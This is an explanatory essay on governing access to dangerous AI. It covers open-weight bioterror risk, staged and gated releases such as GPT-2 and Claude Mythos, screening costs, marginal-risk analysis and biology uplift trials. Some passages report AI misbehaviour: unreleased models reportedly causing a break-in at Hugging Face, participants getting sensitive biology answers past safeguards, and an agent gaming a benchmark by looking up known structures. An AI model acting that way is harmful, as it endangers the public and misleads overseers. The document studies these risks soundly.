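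A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 deaths a year. A toll of 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much worse pandemic. Greenblatt calls the 100,000 figure very uncertain because it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are and whether one attack would inspire others. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

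Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the deaths. Open weights help outside researchers learn how to control later systems, and they show the public what AI can do. He puts the chance that AI takes over from humanity at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average across possible futures.

The argument depends mostly on that last number. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion deaths, so 100,000 deaths caused by a release would be offset if the release reduced the expected toll by one part in 16,000. A reader who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of one part in 80, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights might also make a takeover more likely by helping outsiders build more capable systems.

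One commenter objected that safety researchers mostly worked with small open models and had barely used the largest ones. If so, researchers could get most of the benefit of open models without developers releasing the most dangerous weights. Greenblatt expected researchers to move to larger models but agreed that the benefit was uncertain.

He says releasing models at this level of capability would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he does not campaign for it. He also advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against it. He would probably oppose open weights for more capable models, such as ones that sped up AI research progress about 1.5 times. He wants developers to remove virology data from the training material, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, and he wants DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers much better.

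### Who wants restriction now

By late 2026, some of the people asking for restriction worked at the leading companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. It also reported that the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and that some insiders wanted them to stop training new ones.

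Developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, goes much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. People would keep access to current, safe applications. MIRI argues in its *Summary* (2026) that limits on training alone would not last, because better algorithms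 and hardware keep lowering the cost of building a dangerous system.

A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the research that governments would restrict, including methods that make leading models more capable or cheaper to develop, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. Papers on training with consumer hardware are especially useful to universities that cannot afford large computers, so the treaty would deprive poorer researchers of some of the work that helps them most.

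Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2001 letter against *Machine Learning*'s subscription fees. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The two positions are consistent, since a person can want ordinary papers to be free and still want the most dangerous systems under control.

Some people who want to stop the most advanced AI do not want to ban open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that current open models cannot start improving themselves and are probably falling further behind AI companies' internal models. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

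### Security as a cover for commerce

Security restrictions also shut out competitors, so critics suspect that their real purpose is often commercial. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) recounts that Musk's lawsuit called OpenAI "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. Musk's accusation is less credible because he agreed to less openness in 2016 and later started a competitor. Sutskever's email is better evidence, because in it he says that sharing everything is the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". The main text of OpenAI's post cuts the quotation off before this point, but Willison (2024) gives the rest. OpenAI was open at least partly for commercial reasons, so it would be surprising if its later reasons for secrecy were purely about safety.

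Bostrom himself warns in *Information Hazards* that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. But the danger can be real even if the motives for restriction are mixed, and companies can also profit from release. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits before safety by releasing too much.

How much a company gives up by restricting access is some evidence of whether its security concerns are sincere. A company that sells the use of a model while hiding its weights and methods gives up little, so its security claims deserve more suspicion. One that keeps a finished model from paying customers loses revenue, though it may still use the model to get ahead in its own research. If outsiders could examine the evidence of danger, they would not have to guess at motives. This matters for cases such as the encryption findings that Anthropic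 and OpenAI withheld in December 2026.

Restriction also leaves the danger inside the company. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Who answers to the people shut out

Voters can remove their government but not the head of an AI company, and people in other countries can remove neither. People who lose access usually have no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. Article IX of the draft treaty would give enforcement to public bodies by requiring each country to have an agency that can penalise restricted research. For citizens of a democracy that signs, this is better than leaving the decision to companies, but it does little for researchers anywhere else.

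Adding gatekeepers can make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action. If ten bodies each have a veto, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 40%. A majority vote avoids this, but someone has to choose the voters. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the vote should go only to those able to publish or to everyone the decision would affect.

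Supporters of restriction can reply that publishers are no more accountable than those who restrict access. The people who would die in a pandemic have no vote on whether a company releases its weights. Greenblatt thinks such a release might do more good than harm, but still calls it "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as an informed citizens' assembly, makes the decision.

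## The case for graded access

Supporters of graded access think developers have options between fully open and fully closed. A developer can publish a paper but withhold the model, release a weak version before a strong one, or let a hospital use a system that the public cannot. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together to agree on good practice, thinks researchers should usually publish as openly as possible. For riskier work, it suggests degrees of openness. Authors might delay a paper until defences are ready, announce a release date in advance so that others can prepare, or share the work only with people who ask for it.

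Graded access is meant to keep most of the benefits of openness with less of the danger. It works only if somebody can tell good uses or users from bad ones without unreasonably burdening the people they turn away.

### Using a system without holding it

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, doubts that developers can separate good uses from bad by choosing which information to release, because instructions for making or running something usually serve many purposes. People need a certain amount of knowledge to use the technology at all, and once they have it, they can use it for anything.

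His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people could not get it to work, but others found substitute code online and got the whole chatbot running, including its offensive replies.

Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which a developer can keep the model file and still let people use the model. This requires controls on who may use the system and for what, as well as controls that stop users from copying or altering it to escape those limits. Both are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers.

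OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an early example of graded access. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could enforce these rules and change them. Customers could still try to train an imitation on the model's answers, but a host can slow this down by limiting the number of questions.

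Researchers who want to study the inside of a model lose more under this arrangement than ordinary users do. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. Similarly, a researcher studying spoofing could send a program to a stock exchange, which could run it on its records and return only totals. However, the developer or exchange learns what the researcher is looking for and can refuse to run an analysis that might embarrass it.

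Hosting also costs money that many university laboratories do not have. Shevlane's answer is a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use what.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a cruder form of graded access in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn two sentences about unicorns in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news article. Machine-learning researchers expected one another to share such advances. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that OpenAI withheld most of this one because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam.

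It then released larger versions over about nine months. Size here means the number of weights, also called parameters.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | A version with 117 million parameters, for everyone |
| May | 345 million, for everyone; 762 million and 1.5 billion, for selected partners working on countermeasures |
| August | The 762 million version, for everyone |
| November | The full 1.5 billion version, for everyone |

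Some observers approved of OpenAI's restraint, while others accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Crootof recounts that several developers followed OpenAI's example. The makers of Grover, a similar model, kept their largest version back, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. Connor Leahy, who described himself as a "curious hacker", built his own copy of the full GPT-2 and decided not to release it. But in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a copy they had built. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, OpenAI's restraint could delay release only until somebody else judged the risk differently.

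When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode is weak evidence for either side, because the lack of observed misuse could have several explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, as critics argued. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it, since nobody monitors copies that people run on their own computers.

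Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless writing, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. Crootof defends the release because OpenAI described what the full model could do and explained why it was withholding it, so outsiders could dispute its reasons. When a company has to explain such a decision, it is also easier to detect whether it is using safety as a pretext.

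### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos in 2026 was also gradual, but the company kept the model on its own and its partners' servers and increased the number of users instead of the size of the model. About 50 organisations had access in April through Project Glasswing. AWS offered the model only to organisations on an approved list, with priority for companies critical to the internet and for maintainers of open-source software, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

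Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. It acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching these flaws had become the bottleneck. It also added about 150 organisations, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

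Anthropic did not open the model to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that could reliably stop attacks without also blocking defensive work. It urged defenders to adapt quickly, since it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations that had access.

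The company has since moved from choosing partners to taking applications. On 30 November it opened the latest version to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In August it added "Blue" and "Red" tiers to Daybreak, its security programme (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In November it released a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI says it also trained this model to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). This training supplements the controls on who may use the model.

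### How an access programme works

To apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher who earns rewards by reporting flaws to software companies needs a paid account. She uses an online portal to describe her work and how she will use the model. She then shows a passport or another official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie with her phone. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

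If it approves her, the model will help her with some work it refuses to do for the public, such as analysing malicious software. She may look for flaws independently and report them under a company's published rules. She needs separate approval to work for clients. The programme still forbids some uses for everyone in it, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

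The programme has three levels.

| Level | Main purpose | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

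The higher levels have much stricter requirements. A small firm that tests clients' security and lacks the usual industry credentials can still apply for Red Team access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and uses company-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top level.

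Once people have access, Anthropic keeps records of what they do, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. The programme normally requires that staff can review activity that an automated check has flagged. Some organisations have exemptions. Logging lets the company catch a person who passed the identity check and then misused the model, but it also creates a risk for honest users. A security researcher's questions may describe unrepaired flaws, which would be useful to anyone who stole the records.

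Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to the same company after seven days.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a similar scheme, in which buying a contract does not guarantee access to the company's specialised security model. Approved users may not pass their access to customers, and they may not test systems without permission. The permitted work has included cryptographic research, which became disputed in December 2026. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund, and it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Outside AI, India applies a related idea to automated trading by having exchanges register trading programs.

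### Model weights and papers in tiers

A hosted service does not help people who need the weights, for example to run a model on private medical records. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release each model according to how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download its weights. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox", a closed environment, without downloading the weights.

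The proposal for graded access draws on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to volunteers' health and genetic data. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

Verified downloads have a serious weakness, because an approved user can pass the weights on. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. A leak from a medical database harms the patients in it, but a leaked model gives its full capability to anyone who downloads it. Özcan and colleagues hope better ways of tracing copies will eventually help, but concede that people can get around the current ones. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world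 without them.

Tiers would also need common standards, because restricting a model to the top tier protects nobody if a competitor gives away one with the same abilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss by training it to do harmful tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

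Access to a paper's contents can also be graded. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published by Wittmann and colleagues in *Science* in October 2025, is about AI protein design and the screening of DNA orders. The main findings are public, but the riskier data and methods are held by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want them must give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the material by how hazardous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement not to pass it on. Under the arrangement, material can be made public if the danger fades, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

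The committee has no product to sell, so it has less reason than an AI company to keep competitors out. But once approved researchers receive the data, the protection depends on their keeping a promise.

### Review before publication

Someone has to decide which tier a piece of work belongs in. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that each leading AI company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of the company's technical safety, governance and security teams.

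The board would first read the abstract of each proposed paper and let most through at that stage. Members would read the rest in full, consider the possible consequences of publication, and send the company's leaders a recommendation within perhaps two weeks. They could recommend publication, oppose it, or ask for changes such as removing details of a model's training. Given how much the companies were publishing at the time, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need a full review.

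The proposal would make it harder to publish dangerous research carelessly, but it would do less about a company that wants to publish or stay silent for profit. The board's members would be employees, and Wasil and colleagues recognise that a member who opposed a paper the company's leaders liked might fear retaliation. They leave each company to decide whether the board's verdict is binding, and they expect the board to consider corporate interests as well as catastrophic risks. An outside body might eventually take over, which would remove some of these pressures.

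A general review requirement could also hurt small organisations. The Partnership on AI warns that they may lack the staff for it, and that a cumbersome process encourages researchers to avoid review. Letting low-risk papers through without a full review reduces both problems.

A second proposal from Wasil and colleagues aims to protect scientists who delay a paper from losing credit for the discovery. In the 17th century, Robert Hooke protected his credit by publishing his law of springs as an anagram, which later proved that he had known it. Today a laboratory could put a dated paper in an encrypted store with a note explaining why it was holding the paper back. If another team published the same finding, the laboratory would release its own version to show that it had been first. If nobody did within a set time, it could choose to publish anyway.

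This would reduce what groups lose by holding back, though it would not stop a careless group from publishing. The second paper might add details the first lacked, so someone should still check it before release.

### What a screening check costs

Even an accurate check turns away many honest people when bad actors are rare. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a model, 100 of them are malicious, and the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

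| | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious applicants | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 honest applicants | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,085 people refused, fewer than 2% are malicious, so the check turns away about 56 honest people for each bad actor it stops. That is worthwhile if one misuser could use the model to help start a pandemic, but it may not be if the model can only explain how exchanges detect spoofing.

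The harm done by restricting access also depends on what people can still use after a refusal. Somebody who fails Anthropic's check can still use the public models, so they lose only what the restricted version adds. That difference is small for most programmers, but for a researcher whose job is to analyse malicious software, it may be the only reason to apply.

An appeal could reduce the harm. If a second review admitted 80% of the honest people refused but also 10% of the malicious ones, another 3,996 honest applicants would get in, along with nine more malicious ones. Repeated applications are riskier. If malicious people had an independent 10% chance each time they applied, more than half would succeed within seven attempts. This is a good reason to check identity, which lets the company connect a new application with an old refusal.

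Suppose screening turns away 90 of 100 people who would misuse a model. The ten who get through matter much more if the developer lets approved people download the weights than if it hosts the model itself. A host can watch ten accounts and close them, but if the weights can be downloaded, any one of the ten can post a copy for the other 90 to use.

The real error rates may be quite different from these. Companies will also find it easier to notice when they have refused an honest person than when they have admitted a bad actor, because only the honest person will complain.

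### Who gets in

The main objection to graded access is that gatekeepers trust people who resemble themselves. An independent researcher in Nairobi may be just as honest as a large American company but lack its security department, its legal team and a name the reviewer recognises.

The early evidence supports the objection. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic. Ten are large companies, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and the other is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. All 11 are based in the United States. But several compete with Anthropic or sell it computing power, so the list does not look like an attempt to keep rivals out.

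In its defence, Anthropic says it chose organisations by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most users with a limited number of places, but it will favour big institutions even if the people choosing have no prejudice. The June group was also more varied. It spanned more than 15 countries and included non-profits, hospital suppliers, and water and power organisations.

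A US government order on 12 June then reduced foreign organisations' access to Anthropic's models. It required the company to suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide, as reported in iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Some American companies, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the earlier preview version, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

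Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). An unnamed source in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) said these organisations included many of the Fortune 500. A European public agency with an obvious defensive purpose therefore fared worse than private firms in the United States.

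Anthropic has admitted some individuals and small firms to its application programme, though individuals can now reach only its lowest level. One practitioner, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), had work blocked by Claude in the morning and was admitted by the afternoon. Mondoo, a security company far smaller than the launch partners, says it was also admitted.

OpenAI refused another researcher, who described the experience in a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher worked for a very large company but had applied privately, for research outside the job. The application failed even though the identity check succeeded, and customer support could not escalate the case. Anthropic had admitted the same person immediately. The researcher suspected a software fault, but that would still leave an honest applicant without a remedy.

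Three accounts from people who chose to write about their experience cannot show how often small or foreign applicants fail. Companies would have to publish how many applicants they admit and refuse, by country and type of applicant. The written rules do show where foreigners are likely to have trouble. The grounds for refusal in the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include two that an honest researcher under an authoritarian government can do nothing about: the applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access.

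In reply to the wider worry about power, Shevlane argues that releasing a model to everyone lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that the main beneficiaries may be those who are already powerful. For example, an employee cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane would have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, so that the public has some influence over those rules.

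That answers the charge that companies are unaccountable better than it answers the complaint of foreign users. An elected government issued the June order, but ENISA had no say in it. Kembery and colleagues suggest more modest protections that would help users anywhere. Companies would publish in advance their criteria for widening or withdrawing access, and governments would consider how to help people who lose it. A security team could then at least keep a second tool ready in case it lost access to its model during a repair.

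## How much publication adds to what bad actors can already do

Much of the dispute over access is about marginal risk, the harm a release would make possible beyond what bad actors could already do. Restricting a paper or model protects nobody if they could do the same harm without it, but there is a strong case for withholding it if they would need it to do that harm. People often argue about marginal risk without saying what they are comparing the release with.

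### Six steps, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. Phishing is a useful example because it is so ordinary. A fraudster sends a message that seems to come from a bank or a colleague and tricks the reader into giving away a password or money.

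| Step | Applied to phishing |
|---|---|
| Name the threat | A small gang uses an open-weight model to write emails that steal passwords from a company's staff |
| Existing risk | Gangs already write such emails themselves or copy old ones |
| Existing defences | Spam filters, browser warnings, a second code at login |
| Evidence of added risk | Whether the gang deceives more people with the model than without it |
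| Ease of new defence | Whether email companies can improve their filters, perhaps with AI |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | For example, that filters do not rely on bad spelling to spot a fraud |

Some invented figures show why the comparison matters. Suppose the gang sends 10,000 emails and filters stop 95% of them, so 500 arrive.

| What the gang uses | Readers deceived | Victims |
|---|---|---|
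| No AI | 1% | 5 |
| A closed model over the internet | 2% | 10 |
| An open-weight model | 2.4% | 12 |

The open-weight model adds seven victims if the gang would otherwise have no AI, but only two if it could have used the closed model. If email companies then improve their filters to stop 98% of the messages, only 200 arrive and the gang deceives about five people with the open-weight model, as many as it deceived without AI before the filters improved.

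The model could also save the gang time. If it let them send ten times as many emails, there would be 120 victims under the original filters. A study that measured only how persuasive each email was would miss this.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that filters can catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. They also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because its safeguards may fail. An open-weight release adds less to what bad actors can already do when the safeguards on closed models are weak.

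### The evidence in 2024 and since

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in all but one. Without calling the incomplete studies wrong, they concluded that none was enough by itself to show that open-weight models had increased the danger. For instance, a model could give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so could an ordinary internet search.

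They then assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models let people without technical skill make pictures of a specific person, often on an ordinary laptop, and there had already been victims.

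The first of these judgements assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, which now looks doubtful. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its security fixes some time before the update reaches users. With $1,000 of computing, the model used the published fixes to develop attacks that worked on six recent versions of Firefox. The experiment shows that a criminal could use the model this way, but it is not evidence that any has.

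Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

Risk can build up unnoticed if each developer compares its model with the last one released. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, a new model, helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Beam gave less help in this sample, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the developer treated the result as only one piece of evidence.

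Measuring how much a release adds to existing risk is a reasonable way to judge that release, but it can miss the combined effect of several. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% from the level after the previous one, every developer can say that its own model adds little, although together they raise the risk by 63%. Also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what a novice could do in 2022, would show the total increase.

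### Trials with novices

The fourth step, evidence of added risk, is the hardest. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have given one group AI and another only the internet. They call the difference in performance "uplift".

Early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams played attackers, and a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. Neither found a significant effect. A later trial found that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53.

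Two larger trials published in February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people problems to solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had people do laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

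| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Comparison group | Internet, no AI | Internet, no AI |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result | 4.16 times more accurate with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Ratio, 95% confidence interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

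In computer-based tests, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. If people could get this much from closed models in 2025, releasing a similar model's weights would have added less to what bad actors could do than many people feared.

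Participants in the trial knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online, but these flaws alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect.

Only nine people completed the core laboratory tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes, and they calculated that with so few, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

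The trial showed some signs that AI helped. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

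### Was it the hands or the advice?

Both groups in the laboratory trial said that YouTube was their most helpful resource. This fits a common explanation for the result, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. If that is the main barrier, a model that answers questions in text will not help a novice much, however capable it becomes.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause of failure, faulty planning. One task included a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the participants with AI, 56 had asked for the right materials, but many of them had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. The original analysis counted all 56, so the 12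 who finished the task gave a success rate of 21%, and poor lab technique seemed to be the problem. Among the 29 with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%.

The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift. They can't say how many of the people with a bad plan would have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% is the most favourable reading.

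By their analysis, the 2025 result is a poor guide to the risk from current models. Hong and colleagues themselves warned against treating their findings as a worst case. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. The trial ended in August 2025 and was published six months later, by which time the companies had newer models.

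### Reading about something and doing it

A bad actor usually needs several things at once, and a paper supplies only one of them. Imagine someone who has a 50% chance of finding the right method, a 10% chance of having the skill to use it and a 10% chance of getting the materials. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%

A paper that explains the method perfectly would raise the first figure to 100% and the overall chance to 1%. An AI tutor that also raised the chance of having the skill from 10% to 30% would bring the overall chance to 3%. A company that refused to sell the materials could reduce the overall chance to nearly zero without anyone censoring a paper.

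In trading, too, a paper can describe a profitable strategy without giving the reader the capital, the fast connection to an exchange or the private data that the strategy may need.

Researchers disagree about how long the need for skill will remain a barrier to misusing biology. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is unwise. Trials of complete novices could also miss some of the risk from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers.

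Machines may also take over some of the manual work. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) thinks such laboratories could make both useful and dangerous work easier. But people built and stocked the Shanghai laboratory and sometimes had to repair it, and its demonstrations do not show that a novice could use it to do harm.

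### Rebuilding a tool from its description

When the dangerous thing is software, there may be no physical work to do. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents could rebuild specialised biology tools from what the tools' makers had published. The researchers were from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

They gave each agent either a paper's abstract or the whole paper, along with the training data, one GPU and 12 hours, but no internet access. They then compared the tool it built with the original on one chosen measure, with 100% meaning equal performance. The best attempts by Claude Opus 5, the strongest agent overall, scored as follows.

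| Tool | From the abstract | From the full paper | Average cost of an attempt, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed closed-source tool for designing molecules | 101.8% | 101.4% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 102.5% | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | 57.9% | 60.0% | $31.24 |

A score above 100% means the agent tuned its tool to the chosen measure, not that it built a better tool. The agents succeeded with the two simpler tools and failed with the most complex one. Even the 60% score overstates how well that attempt went, because nearly all its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher only by looking up known structures instead of designing new ones.

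Publishing a paper can let others rebuild a tool that its developer has kept private. The molecule-design tool had never been released, yet all four agents matched it from the abstract alone. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, refused to do the work, but two of the four agents ran on open-weight models, which no company could have blocked.

The code for the other two tools is public, so the agents may have remembered some of it from training. That explains less about the unreleased tool, although its paper was public too. The researchers also gave the agents the training data. A bad actor without that data would have to collect it, and would need far more computing power to build a larger tool. Developers might therefore do better to withhold hazardous data than to leave the method out of a paper.

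### How restricted work gets out

Researchers often make the same discoveries independently because they read the same papers and work on the same problems. Two students released their own copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the model.

Leaks can be faster. Meta's first LLaMA model stayed among approved researchers for only about a week.

A competitor can also use a method called distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be cheap. At $16 per million tokens, the price mentioned earlier for answers from a rented Llama model, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $16,000. Training the stronger model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

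Distillation copies only what the stronger model outputs. If that model refuses questions about dangerous viruses, the competitor gets only refusals on that subject, though its own model may still become more capable in general. Nobody outside a company can distil a model that the company keeps entirely to itself, so full secrecy protects against distillation better than paid access does.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

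All these routes, along with developers' own research, help open-weight models catch up with closed models. The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find how much earlier a closed model first reached the same test score.

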